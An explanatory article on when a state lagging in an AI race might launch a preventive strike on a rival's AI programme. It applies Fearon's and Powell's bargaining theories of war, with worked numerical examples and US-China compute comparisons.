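# Preventive strikes on a rival's AI programme: when a lagging state might attack the leader, and how predictability and visibility change the risk

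## What is a preventive strike on an AI programme, and who might launch one?

A state that sees a rival about to gain a lasting lead through artificial intelligence (AI) might consider destroying the rival's means of developing it. Such an attack would be preventive, because it would aim to stop a rival that is not about to attack from becoming dangerous later. Levy's *Preventive War* describes this kind of war as the use of military force to forestall an adverse shift in power between two states. In a preemptive strike, the attacker believes that the other side is about to attack. Israel has provided textbook examples of both. In June 1967 it bombed Egypt's airfields while Egyptian troops were massing near the border, which most writers count as preemption. Its 1981 strike on an unfinished Iraqi reactor was preventive, since the reactor was years away from yielding a weapon.

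*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a study of how superpowers might behave in an AI race, gives the starkest version of the AI case. It assumes that AI will come to do most AI research. The state with the best AI then also improves its AI fastest, so the gap between the leader (the state ahead) and the laggard (a rival behind it) can only grow. At some point the laggard's government sees that waiting will worsen its position and that it will lose everything unless it stops the leader's programme now. It probably strikes, and a very destructive war follows. The study calls this a "preemptive attack", but "preventive" is the better word because the leader is not about to attack anyone. The usual explanation for why the two governments would not make a deal instead is a commitment problem, meaning that the side growing stronger cannot bind itself to honour the deal later.

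### The means of attack

"Preventive" describes a government's motive, which it could act on in several ways. Covert sabotage damages a programme while hiding who did it, or even that anyone did. A cyberattack works through computer networks and is often covert, though a government could carry one out openly as a warning. A physical strike uses bombs, missiles or drones against buildings and equipment, and is very hard to disown. In a general war, the two countries' armed forces fight each other well beyond any AI site. Hardly any government would choose general war to slow down research, but a smaller attack could escalate into one.

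In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) place the first three on a single scale, from covert cyberattacks to "kinetic" (physical) strikes on data centres. It still helps to distinguish them, because a government that would approve one might refuse another. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) doubt that cyberattacks would be enough to eliminate a rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they do not rule it out, because Washington risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, and they think either government might take the same risk to prevent a rival's permanent dominance.

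### The parts of an AI programme

An attacker might try to destroy the programme's chips, which are the specialised processors that do the arithmetic. It might also strike the data centres that house and cool tens of thousands of these chips, or the power stations and transmission lines that supply the data centres. Other possible targets are the researchers who design and run the experiments, the algorithms they use to train a model, and the model's weights, which are the billions of numbers, adjusted gradually during training, that make up the finished model.

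A strike can destroy only some parts of an AI programme, such as its chips, data centres and power equipment, which are heavy, costly and fixed in place. At Huawei's site in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, land clearing began in October 2023 and the first building was running by June 2025, according to *Huawei Horinger* (2026), an entry in the research group Epoch AI's data centre directory. The three buildings in operation there by August 2026 had cost an estimated $6.4 billion. Much of the supply for such sites comes from elsewhere. Rendall and colleagues point out that a large share of the world's advanced chips comes from Taiwan, and they expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to end in war.

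Algorithms and weights are information. An engineer can remember a method, and a company can copy the weights, which are a computer file, to several places. Some developers keep the weights private, and their models are called "closed" or "proprietary". Others publish the weights, so anyone can download, run and build on the model, and no attack could undo the release. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* tracks these releases. Researchers are as vulnerable to a bomb as anyone, but they can move away and teach others.

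Private companies own most of these parts in the United States, but *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) gives reasons to speak of a state's programme anyway. The US government buys AI from these companies for military use, and in 2025 it made awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI with a ceiling of $200 million. Its ties to them may become closer in future. A foreign government may also assume close ties where few exist. When AlphaGo, a program from Google's subsidiary DeepMind, reached superhuman strength at the board game Go, Chinese military researchers took it as a sign of American state power.

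### What the laggard is afraid of

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human performance across a broad range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. A lagging state might tolerate a rival reaching either of these a little earlier if it could count on getting there soon afterwards. The problem is the possibility of an intelligence explosion, which is rapid AI progress that comes from AI systems improving AI. Better systems speed up research, which yields still better systems, and this loop could also include the design and manufacture of chips. Rendall and colleagues think the current role of AI coding agents in AI engineering is arguably an early stage of this.

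A short lead could then turn into a long one. William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, think a century's worth of technological progress in a decade is likely if developers keep scaling AI up without agreeing to slow down. At that tenfold pace, a three-month head start would contain two and a half years of progress at the old rate. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas still have to go through procurement and production, which take time. In a RAND model of competing blocs, the two sides converge under some conditions, while under others the gap grows irreversibly. In some of these runaway cases, the best AI directly speeds up further AI progress. In others, wide use of AI earns money that pays for more AI.

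A runaway lead would end in a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough power to prevail over all rivals and to keep that position. Whether AI could confer this is disputed, and the dispute is mostly about nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after a nuclear attack. As long as the lagging state keeps this capability, the leader can outgrow and outspend it but cannot safely threaten its existence. To gain a decisive advantage, the leader would therefore have to reduce the expected harm from retaliation to a level it could accept, and Patell and Guest stress that many demanding technical conditions would have to be met first.

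Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that a large AI lead could let one nuclear power disarm another without devastating retaliation, which no state has been able to do for decades. Hendrycks and colleagues list ways this might happen: sensors that reveal submarines under the sea, AI that finds every mobile missile launcher, and a missile defence that stops whatever is left. The political scientist James Fearon argues that states could defeat such methods with countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment, in an interview with 80,000 Hours, calls nuclear deterrence a key check on what technologically powerful states can impose on weaker ones. Whether an AI lead could remove that check depends on whether anyone, even with superintelligent help, will make the necessary inventions,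 and nobody can settle that in 2026.

Patell and Guest argue that the threat of a decisive advantage could tempt America's adversaries into preventive conflict even if no such advantage is technically possible. Governments act on what they fear, so the risk may be real before anyone knows whether such an advantage is possible.

### From Bostrom to the policy debate

The idea predates the present rivalry. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the first project to build a superintelligence could gain a decisive strategic advantage over everyone else. Rendall and colleagues draw on the book to argue that states have fought preventive wars when they feared a rival's decisive advantage, and that a state would be especially likely to take such risks if a rival's AI were visibly undergoing an intelligence explosion. Scholars of international relations, meanwhile,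 wrote mostly about narrow AI, which works only within a specific domain.

In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI. That December, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argued in *The Manhattan Trap* that the case for racing undermines itself, because if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and states put survival first, a race to build it makes war between great powers more likely.

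The policy debate proper began in 2025. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, published that spring, Hendrycks and two co-authors, one of them a former chief executive of Google, proposed a deterrence regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. The same year, Burdette and Demelash of RAND, a US research institute, asked in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* whether the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI) could tempt states to fight, either to secure its advantages for themselves or to deny them to a rival. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, published by Perry World House and RAND that September, collects expert views on questions including whether AGI would change the nuclear balance at all. Patell and Guest put Hendrycks and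 his co-authors at the high end of opinion on the likelihood of preventive conflict, and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

### Who leads and who lags

In December 2026 the United States leads in AI and China is its nearest rival. The size of the gap depends heavily on what one measures.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the best open-weight model's score on a capability index. On 3 December the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, with a score of 337. Claude Fable 5.1, from the American company Anthropic, had reached that level 93 days earlier, so China's best open model was about three months behind. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a stronger open model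 comes out. Epoch AI, using its own index, finds an average lag of four months for open-weight models since January. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports a small gap at launch on a third index, where Kimi scored 55, behind only one model, which scored 58. All of these comparisons leave out anything that laboratories have built but not released.

The hardware looks quite different. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate for Epoch AI that the Horinger site has the computing power of about 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a common yardstick, with a 90% interval from 36,000 to 141,000. The central estimate is about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the SpaceX site in Tennessee that is the largest in the world. In a broad search, they found only two other Chinese data centres likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

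Comparing single sites is narrow, and wider comparisons give different ratios. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Nvidia to produce roughly 25 times as much total computing power as Huawei, but Nvidia's chips go to buyers in many countries. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, credit the United States with 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity and China with more than 24. That ratio is little more than two to one, but it covers data centres of every kind, and less efficient chips do less computation per gigawatt.

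China can be only three months behind with so much less hardware partly because an index score measures the quality of a single model, and training one good model takes only part of a country's chips. Total capacity determines how many experiments researchers can run and how many copies of a model can work at once. Following is also easier than leading. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a commentator's newsletter, attributes the closeness of Chinese companies to smuggled Nvidia chips, Nvidia chips rented abroad, and training on the outputs of American models. Washington and the American laboratories moved against all three in November 2026, and in Parekh's account the American lead grows to nine months, from between three and six. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) had already predicted that China would probably match American models that year while the United States kept far more,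 and more advanced, chips.

The choice of measure could matter a good deal to the Chinese government. A three-month lag looks recoverable, but a fourteenfold gap between the biggest sites looks much worse. This is especially so if AI systems take over AI research, because the number of artificial researchers a country can run depends on its chips.

China lags on either measure, so it is the likelier attacker in the central case. The roles could be reversed. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, recommends an exercise to test when the United States might intervene against a Chinese AGI. Smaller countries have less scope to act. In *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, middle powers are largely unable to make a superpower stop, and many could only ally with one and hope it wins.

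### Predictability and visibility

According to the same study, the laggard is likely to strike if the course of AI research is highly predictable or the leader's operations are highly visible. Both conditions affect when the laggard's government expects to reach the threshold, the point after which it believes it can no longer stop the leader or catch up.

Predictability is how accurately a rival can forecast when the leader will reach that threshold. It is higher when progress follows steady trends and lower when progress comes in jumps. CFG, a European think tank, describes one steady trend, in which training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010.

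Visibility is how much of the leader's AI sites, resources and progress a rival can observe. Cottier and Bye could estimate Horinger's capacity from the cooling units visible in commercial satellite images, but those images can't show a better training algorithm.

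## Why would a state that is falling behind fight rather than bargain?

Governments know before they start a war that it will destroy lives, money and equipment. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asked why two governments that both expect such losses do not agree on the outcome a war would probably bring, without fighting. The same puzzle arises in an AI race. The leader would surely rather give up some of the gains from AI than have its data centres bombed, and the laggard would rather take a share than gamble on a war.

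In Fearon's illustration, two players are dividing $100. They can agree on a split, or each can pay $20 to fight for an even chance of winning the whole sum. Fighting is worth $30 to each player, the average winnings of $50 minus the $20 cost. Many splits give both players more than $30, and both would do better with any of these than by fighting. This holds as long as the players can divide the money finely and neither likes gambling.

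Fearon argues that the usual explanations of war don't show why the two sides failed to find a deal that both would have preferred. Scholars say that nobody polices the world, that each side expected to gain, or that one side was rising, but these only explain why a government might find war tempting. He argues that rational governments can miss such a deal because of private information or a commitment problem.

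### When each side knows something the other does not

A government knows more about its own forces and its willingness to fight than its rival does. Suppose both players in the $100 game are certain they would win. Each then values war at $80, and no division of the $100 gives both of them at least that much. Talking may not resolve the disagreement, because each side has a reason to exaggerate its strength and the other side knows it.

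Japan was in this position before it attacked Russia in 1904. Its spies had given it good information about Russian weaknesses in north-east Asia, and it knew better than any European power how good its own army had become. The Tsar's government thought Japan would not dare attack, and refused repeated offers of a compromise. Fearon argues that Japan could not correct this mistake, because the Russians had no reason to believe a claim of strength, and explaining in detail how Japan planned to win would have made winning harder.

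AI could make states misjudge their relative strength more often. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that assessments of what it can do are often wrong. A government might also enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its networks. Both sides could then go to war expecting to win.

Better information would prevent a war of this kind, but it would not solve a commitment problem, which can lead to war even when both governments know everything about each other.

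### When the stronger side cannot bind itself

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, explains how a shift in power can prevent a bargain. A state that is weak now but will soon be strong must offer its rival at least as much as the rival could get by attacking. It can concede only so much today, so the rest of the offer has to be a promise of future concessions, which it will later be strong enough to refuse. If the shift is large and fast, today's concessions are too small and the rival can't trust the promise, so the rival fights while it still has a good chance of winning.

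Powell puts this into a formula. Let *B* be the total value of what the two states are dividing, now and in the future, and let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be what the rising and the declining state could each secure by fighting. The discount factor δ is the weight that each state gives to next year's benefits compared with this year's. Bargaining is bound to fail when

δ*M*₁(next year) − *M*₁(now) > *B* − [*M*₁(now) + *M*₂(now)].

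War follows when the amount the rising state can take by force grows in a single period by more than everything that peace would save.

Fearon stresses that the declining state attacks because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. Neither state has to be greedy, mistaken or afraid of invasion. In 1914 German leaders worried about the growth of Russian military power. Even if a stronger Russia never attacked, it would have pushed harder in the Balkans, and German and Austrian leaders thought this could break up Austria-Hungary. Russia might gladly have promised to hold back, but everyone could see that it would have no reason to keep the promise. Fearon thinks this made German leaders much more willing to risk a war, though he doesn't claim that it caused the war by itself.

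Bargaining is harder when the thing in dispute is a source of strength. In 1939 Finland refused to give Stalin some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, largely because it expected him to use them to press for more. A deal over advanced chips could face the same problem, since the side that gained chips would be stronger in the next negotiation.

Patell and Guest give two reasons a state leading in AI might later break its promises. A penalty that looks large today may look trivial once AI has made the country vastly richer. The officials who made the promise may also leave office, or want different things once dominance is within reach. Katzke and Futerman are more pessimistic, arguing that no realistic commitment between states can change the incentives when survival is at stake. Patell and Guest think a leader's attempts at reassurance could still help, because a rival that is unsure whether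 the danger is real needs less reassurance than one that is certain.

Levy, drawing on history, sums up the preventive motive as "better now than later", and says that specific quarrels are secondary to the shift in power. The motive is stronger when the expected shift is large, permanent and quick. It is stronger still if the rival is about to cross an important military threshold, such as building its first nuclear weapon. A world with only two great powers adds to the danger, because the declining one has little chance of finding an ally strong enough to protect it. A government has less reason to fight if it could rebuild its economy or armed forces instead, or if it doesn't expect the rival to exploit its new position.

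An AI race between the United States and China, as its most worried observers describe it, meets most of the conditions that strengthen the preventive motive. Power could shift abruptly even without an intelligence explosion, because steady increases in data and computing power can produce jumps in ability. Goldstein makes this point in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, which applies the bargaining theory to a conflict between people and AI systems, but it holds for states as well. But Levy also says he knows of no war in which the preventive motive was enough on its own.

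### A worked example

Suppose two states dispute something worth 1 a year, with a discount factor of 0.9. Owning it for ever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10. Whoever wins a war keeps all of it for ever. The laggard would win with probability 0.5 if it fought this year, but only 0.05 in any later year, because the leader will have pulled far ahead. As in Fearon's model, the leader proposes terms each year and the laggard either accepts them or fights.

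Fighting now gives the laggard half of 10, which is 5, minus the cost of the war. If it keeps the peace, the leader can give it at most the whole good this year, which is worth 1. Next year a war would be worth only 0.05 × 10 = 0.5 to the laggard, minus the cost. If a war costs more than 0.5, fighting next year is worse than getting nothing, so the laggard would have to accept any terms and the leader will take everything. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the laggard, however generous the leader is this year.

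| Cost of war to the laggard | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | Fights |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | Fights |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | Either |
| 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 | Accepts |

If the war costs the leader 3, as it does the laggard, each side can expect only 2 from fighting, while an even split for ever would give each of them 5. The leader would hand over the entire good this year to avoid the war, since it would still have 9 to come. But this year's good is worth only 1, and the laggard needs 2 to do as well as it would by fighting. The laggard would accept an even split for ever if it could rely on it, but next year the leader would have no reason to go on sharing.

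The speed of the laggard's decline matters a great deal. If its chance of winning falls from 0.5 to 0.05 as before, but by 0.05 a year over nine years, there is no war at a cost of 3. The leader can keep the peace by giving the laggard 0.65 of the good in the first year, then 0.60, 0.55 and 0.50, and nothing after that. Each share is small enough for the leader to hand over within the year, and in each of those years the laggard is still strong enough to insist on the next one. If the shift is sudden, the laggard would fight this year if it expected its chance to drop below about 0.41 by next year, so a much smaller drop than the one in the example can cause war if it happens all at once.

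### What the result depends on

The example depends most on the assumption that victory is permanent. If a defeated leader instead rebuilds and eventually takes everything back, then at a cost of 3, a victory has to last at least 16 years before war is better for the laggard than peace. (Fifteen years of possession are worth 7.94, and half of that minus 3 is just under 1.) The exact figure applies only to this example, but an attack that left a rival's researchers and methods intact might set it back for far less time than the laggard needed. Levy similarly argues that the benefit of striking a weapons programme may not be worth the risk if the other side can rebuild within a few years.

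Past preventive attacks are another reason to doubt that victory is final. In Carnegie Council's *The Enduring False Promise of Preventive War, with Scott A. Silverstone* (2019), Silverstone says that in the vast majority of cases the attacker created the greater danger it was trying to avoid, because the attack left behind hostility and a desire for revenge. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) see a gap in the theory that states fight because one cannot trust the other's promises. It is unclear why such states would stop before one destroys the other, since the promises are no more reliable after a battle than before it.

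It also matters who sets the terms later on. In Powell's model of preventive war, the declining state makes the offers, so it can take advantage of the leader's own wish to avoid war. If war costs each side 3, a later war would be worth 9.5 − 3 = 6.5 to the leader, so the laggard could hold out for the other 3.5. Peace would then be worth up to 1 + 0.9 × 3.5 = 4.15 to the laggard, compared with the 2 it could expect from fighting. On these terms, the laggard attacks only if war costs each side less than about 1.9. A laggard that would still have leverage over the leader, such as control of a vital supply or a nuclear arsenal, is closer to Powell's version than to Fearon's.

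The laggard in the example is also quite patient. If its discount factor were 0.85, owning the good for ever would be worth only 6.67, and a war costing 3 would bring it a third of a unit, so it would accept peace. Real politicians may be less patient. Levy quotes the strategist Bernard Brodie, who thought it "most uncharacteristic of politicians" to stake everything now on a speculative gain in the distant future. But Levy also gives evidence that people take bigger risks to avoid a loss than to make a gain, and that they discount future losses less than future gains. A government that expects to decline may therefore be readier to gamble than Brodie believed.

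The example gives the laggard an even chance of winning today, and at a cost of 3 it needs a chance of more than 0.4 for war to be worthwhile. In the AI case, the state that might attack is already behind, so it may not meet this threshold. Levy notes that weak states rarely start preventive wars against stronger rivals whose advantage is growing, although Japan did in 1941. However, China's position in AI doesn't by itself determine its chance of winning a war, because it may still match the leader in other kinds of military power.

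Finally, both sides in the example know exactly what is coming. Suppose instead that the laggard thinks its chance of winning will either collapse to 0.05 next year or stay at 0.5. If it waits and the collapse doesn't come, it can still fight, or bargain from the same strength. If fighting costs it 3, it attacks now only if it thinks the collapse is more than about 44% likely. Patell and Guest expect a real government to be similarly unsure whether the United States is on course for a decisive strategic advantage. It might also expect an American lead to be temporary.

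### States that declined without fighting

Levy himself notes that power shifts often pass without war, and gives examples. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not use force to stop the Soviet Union, and later China, from building nuclear weapons.

*Graceful Decline?* (MacDonald and Parent, 2011) argues that a great power in steep decline can retrench, cutting its commitments abroad to fit its shrinking means, contrary to the belief that it has few options short of preventive war. In a piece published by the University of Notre Dame, Parent calls decline "one of the biggest causes of peace". He says declining states knew that they were getting weaker and that a war they started would end badly for them.

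The Soviet Union let its central European allies go in 1989 and dissolved in 1991 without a major war. Wohlforth (2000), in *Ideology and the Cold War*, argues that Moscow could have lashed out, held on to what it had, or retreated to repair its economy, and that retreat was the most likely choice. A state that knows it is much weaker than its opponent can't sensibly start a preventive war, especially if the opponent has nuclear weapons. Mikhail Gorbachev told the Politburo in 1986 that another round of the arms race would be beyond the country's capabilities and that it would lose. Even most of his conservative critics accepted that some retreat was necessary and argued mainly about its timing and terms.

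A defender of the bargaining theory can answer that it never predicted war in these cases, because the shifts were slow. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, points out that Wohlforth's argument depends on Soviet economic performance having been satisfactory until the mid-1970s and then suddenly worsening. Even on those dates, the downturn began well over a decade before the Soviet Union gave up its position in Europe. Britain's relative decline took longer still. In the example, a shift spread over nine years was slow enough for the two sides to keep the peace through a series of concessions.

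Low hostility helps too. Britain had little reason to think that a stronger United States would threaten its existence. If the laggard in the example expected the leader to leave it an eighth of the good for ever, out of habit or goodwill, then the whole good this year and an eighth of it afterwards would be worth 2.125, slightly more than it could expect from a war costing 3. The laggard would not need a binding promise if it believed that the leader would leave it this share.

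The third reply is that war would have been too destructive. This is clearest in the Soviet case, where both sides had nuclear weapons. In Powell's version of the theory, if a war would destroy half or more of what the two states are fighting over, no shift in power, however large or fast, makes the declining state prefer to fight.

Early American policy towards the Soviet bomb is harder for the theory to explain. The two countries were hostile, the expected shift was large, and for a few years only one of them had nuclear weapons. According to The American Interest (2018), a number of American strategists and the philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to attack before Moscow had a usable nuclear arsenal. President Eisenhower was still considering the idea in 1953. In a letter that Powell quotes, he accepted that the United States could deter a Soviet attack but feared that the expense of doing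 so indefinitely would drive the country either to war or to some form of dictatorship. In that case, he wrote, it would have to consider starting a war at the best moment it could choose. The United States never launched such a war. Levy suggests that the simple model leaves out public opinion, since democratic publics may consider a preventive war wrong, or may see no need for one until something has badly frightened or angered them.

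Holding back is not always safe. Britain and France chose not to fight Germany in 1936, and fought it three years later after it had rearmed. Levy attributes British appeasement largely to the belief that the shift in Germany's favour would be temporary. The theory also has trouble explaining why Germany and Japan fought in the Second World War. Monteiro and Debs (2018), in *An Economic Theory of War*, count both as weak, rising states, and note that Fearon's and Powell's models predict that a rising state will keep the peace and let its power grow.

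These cases are weak evidence for or against the theory. Almost any peace can be explained afterwards by a slow shift in power, low hostility or the prospect of a very destructive war, and historians cannot measure these three factors precisely enough to say which disputes should have ended in war if the theory is right. The factors still help show how AI would differ from the earlier cases. An intelligence explosion would shift power much faster than the decline of Britain or the Soviet Union did. Washington and Beijing also trust each other less than Washington and London did in 1900. Of the three factors, only the prospect of a very destructive war would clearly still discourage an attack, because the United States and China could each retaliate with nuclear weapons.

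That protection depends on how much the laggard thinks it stands to lose. In the example, where the good was worth 1 a year, war damage of 4.5 was enough to deter an attack. If the good is worth 2 a year, fighting is worth 10 − 4.5 = 5.5 and peace at most 2, so the laggard attacks. A government that regards the leader's AI as an economic challenge will find the damage from war far too great, but it may attack if it believes that the country's survival is at stake.

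## What would a lagging government have to believe before it struck, and does any government believe it?

A government that fears for its country's survival may still decide not to attack, because the attack could fail or bring on something just as bad. Burdette and Demelash identify four variables that make preventive attack more or less likely: the kind of power shift the government expects, how well its preventive options would work, what it would lose by using them, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. They ask how rapid progress towards AGI would affect international stability, treating this as a political question rather than a technical one, and don't predict when AGI will arrive.

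### The four variables

A lagging government's decision to strike may depend on how large, fast and lasting it expects the power shift to be. In his newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) quotes Burdette and Demelash's finding that an attack is most likely if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also think the change will be rapid and the first state to build AGI will keep its lead.

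A lagging government could doubt any part of this. Explosive growth might make the leader very rich without protecting it from nuclear retaliation. A military advantage might last only a year, in which case the laggard would only have to hold out that long. Clark puts most weight on how fast AI spreads through the economy and the armed forces. If it spreads slowly, a lagging government may feel it has time to catch up.

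Two reports give good reasons to expect some delay. In *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS report, Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, argues that a state with AGI would still have to turn it into wealth, power and influence. The system would have to do specific valuable tasks more cheaply than the alternatives, and it might not always do so. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* makes a similar argument about war. Armed forces adapt to what their enemies do, which limits how often even a perfect intelligence could win easily. AGI would also face many of the difficulties that already make decisive victories between great powers rare.

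Katzke and Futerman say that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage only if it produced a very rapid leap in military capability and could undermine nuclear deterrents. If the improvement were gradual, other states could keep up with projects of their own. But they also see a danger in slow, visible progress towards dominance, since the losing states would know the result well in advance and have time to intervene. This is hard to reconcile with the bargaining theory, in which a slow shift leaves time for concessions. In the earlier worked example, the laggard accepted four years of shrinking payments and then got nothing. But a government that expected to lose its country's independence might not accept any payment for it.

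Burdette and Demelash write that a state is most likely to attack when it thinks force is a cost-effective way to stop its relative decline. The decision depends on the government's estimate of what a strike would achieve and what harm it would bring on itself, including retaliation. That estimate may be wrong.

Burdette and Demelash's last variable, the apparent inevitability of conflict, covers both invasion and the possibility that a stronger rival will make excessive demands backed by threats. A government could therefore be confident that the leader will never attack and still expect to have to give in to its demands. But a government that believes every prediction about the power of AGI could still feel safe if it trusts the state building it.

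Burdette and Demelash, quoted by Clark, write that leaders might attack, or "roll the iron dice", if they hold these beliefs together: that AGI will leave them permanently at the mercy of enemies committed to their destruction, that force can prevent this, and that the fighting will not grow into a general war that could destroy them anyway. They analyse three scenarios in which preventive pressures might lead to war and conclude that the probability of war is low in absolute terms.

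### How much risk would a government accept?

Simple arithmetic shows why a lagging government would have to hold so many beliefs at once before it struck. Katzke and Futerman point out that full-scale nuclear retaliation would threaten the attacker about as badly as letting the leader finish. Suppose, then, that a lagging government regards nuclear war and the loss of its independence as equally bad, and ignores everything else. Let *q* be the chance that it will lose its independence if it does nothing, *s* the chance that a strike would remove this danger, and *e* the chance that a strike would lead to nuclear war.

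If the government waits, the chance of disaster is *q*. If it strikes, the chance is *e* + (1 − *e*)(1 − *s*)*q*, because disaster comes either through nuclear war or through a strike that fails and leaves the original danger in place. Striking is the better choice when

*e* < *sq* / [1 − (1 − *s*)*q*].

| Chance of losing independence if it waits | Chance that a strike works | Highest acceptable risk of nuclear war |
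|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | 38% |
| 50% | 20% | 17% |
| 20% | 60% | 13% |
| 10% | 60% | 6% |

A government's estimate of its chance of losing independence is the chance that AGI gives the leader a decisive advantage multiplied by the chance that the leader then uses it to subjugate others. If the government puts both at 70%, the result is about 50%. If it puts them at 50% and 20%, the result is 10%, and even a fairly promising strike isn't worth a one-in-ten risk of nuclear war.

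The table probably makes attack look more attractive than it is, because it leaves out the deaths and economic damage of a war that stays conventional and gives the government no alternative except waiting. But the beliefs are not independent, since officials who deeply distrust a rival are likely to think the worst of both its technology and its intentions. Multiplying the probabilities as if they were independent would therefore understate the danger. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* takes a similar approach to the prediction by Hendrycks and his co-authors that states will forcibly stop a rival from racing to superintelligence. It restates the prediction as three claims that lead to two conclusions, and reviews the grounds for them.

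Real officials would have no reliable figures to put in the table. A RAND paper on the same problem, listed by an Argentine military faculty as *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general*, draws on past power shifts and the spread of nuclear weapons. It finds that uncertainty about what AGI will do might make the pressure to act especially strong, but might also discourage leaders from taking a great risk while they can't tell how large or how close the danger is.

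### The leader may be the likelier attacker

Burdette and Demelash also judge, in their other main finding, that a state is more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. A state attacking to preserve its monopoly would be the leader rather than a desperate laggard, since it would already have AGI and be trying to stop a rival that was getting close.

An attack by a leader that already has AGI would still be preventive, because its power relative to its rival will decline once the rival has AGI too. We can use the same formula to see when the leader would be the more dangerous of the two. The leader has less to fear from waiting, since it would still have its own AGI after the rival caught up, so suppose it puts the chance of eventually losing its independence at only 20%. AGI might also help it attack more effectively, so suppose its chance of success is 90%. It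 would then accept a risk of nuclear war of up to about 18%, roughly half what the laggard in the first row of the table would accept. If AGI also improved its defences enough to cut that risk to 10%, the leader would attack, while the laggard, with no such defences, might face a 40% risk and hold back.

The finding could therefore hold simply because leaders have better options than laggards, even if they are no more reckless. It would be much less convincing if AGI did little to protect its owner from retaliation, since the leader would then face much the same risk as the laggard, with less to gain. The early nuclear age is another reason for caution, since the United States did not attack to keep its monopoly on the bomb.

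The United States leads in AI, so the finding suggests that an American attack on China's programme is more likely than a Chinese attack on America's. The overall risk is small, but a policy that addresses only Chinese strikes on American data centres would miss most of it.

A lagging government may still be dangerous, because it can work out that the leader may one day use force to keep its monopoly and may never let it catch up. The expected power shift then looks permanent and conflict looks inevitable, and these are two of the beliefs that favour attacking early. The more likely the leader seems to attack later, the more reason the laggard has to strike before the leader has AGI. A promise by the leader not to attack a rival that is catching up could reduce both dangers, if the rival believed it.

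### Cheaper ways out

A government that believed all of this would still look for something less dangerous than a strike. It could steal the leader's work, train its own models on the outputs of the leader's models, catch up on its own, or accept second place. Each option lowers the chance that waiting ends in disaster, so it also lowers the risk of war that the government should be willing to run.

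Katzke and Futerman focus on theft. A rival that stole the weights of the best American model could close much of the gap at little cost, and they doubt that any security could rule this out. People leak secrets through error, bribery, blackmail or conviction, and even the Manhattan Project leaked important information to the Soviet Union. They conclude that an American superintelligence project faces a dilemma. If espionage is possible, adversaries may keep pace and deny the United States a lasting lead, but if it is impossible, the project may provoke a military attack.

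The table above shows roughly how large this effect is. Suppose a laggard with no spies puts its chance of losing its independence at 50%, and successful espionage would reduce this to 20%. For a strike with a 60% chance of working, blocking the espionage raises the risk of nuclear war the laggard would accept from 13% to 38%. Katzke and Futerman add that very strict security would probably concentrate the project in fewer places, making it more vulnerable to a single attack. If that raised the strike's chance of success from 60% to 80%, the laggard would accept a 44% risk.

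They see only three ways for the United States to race without a serious risk of war, and find something wrong with all of them:

- Its nuclear-armed rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do. But then they would not be racing either, and the United States would have no reason to race against them.
- It might hide how far it had got. They think China would probably notice anyway, from the project's energy use, buildings, supply chains and researchers.
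- China might think it had a good enough chance of winning to make an attack unnecessary. This would require a very close race, in which nobody could afford to spend time on safety.

Katzke and Futerman are arguing against people who want the United States to race to superintelligence. They adopt their opponents' assumption that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage, and show what else would follow from it. They don't try to prove the assumption, and if it is false, most of the pressure to attack disappears.

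Their dilemma is also too simple in places. Espionage is rarely completely possible or impossible, and stolen weights are of limited use without the chips to run them. If AI systems were doing most of the research, a leader with far more chips could keep pulling away even from a rival that had stolen everything. Good spies would therefore reassure Beijing less than the dilemma implies, at least while China is short of advanced chips.

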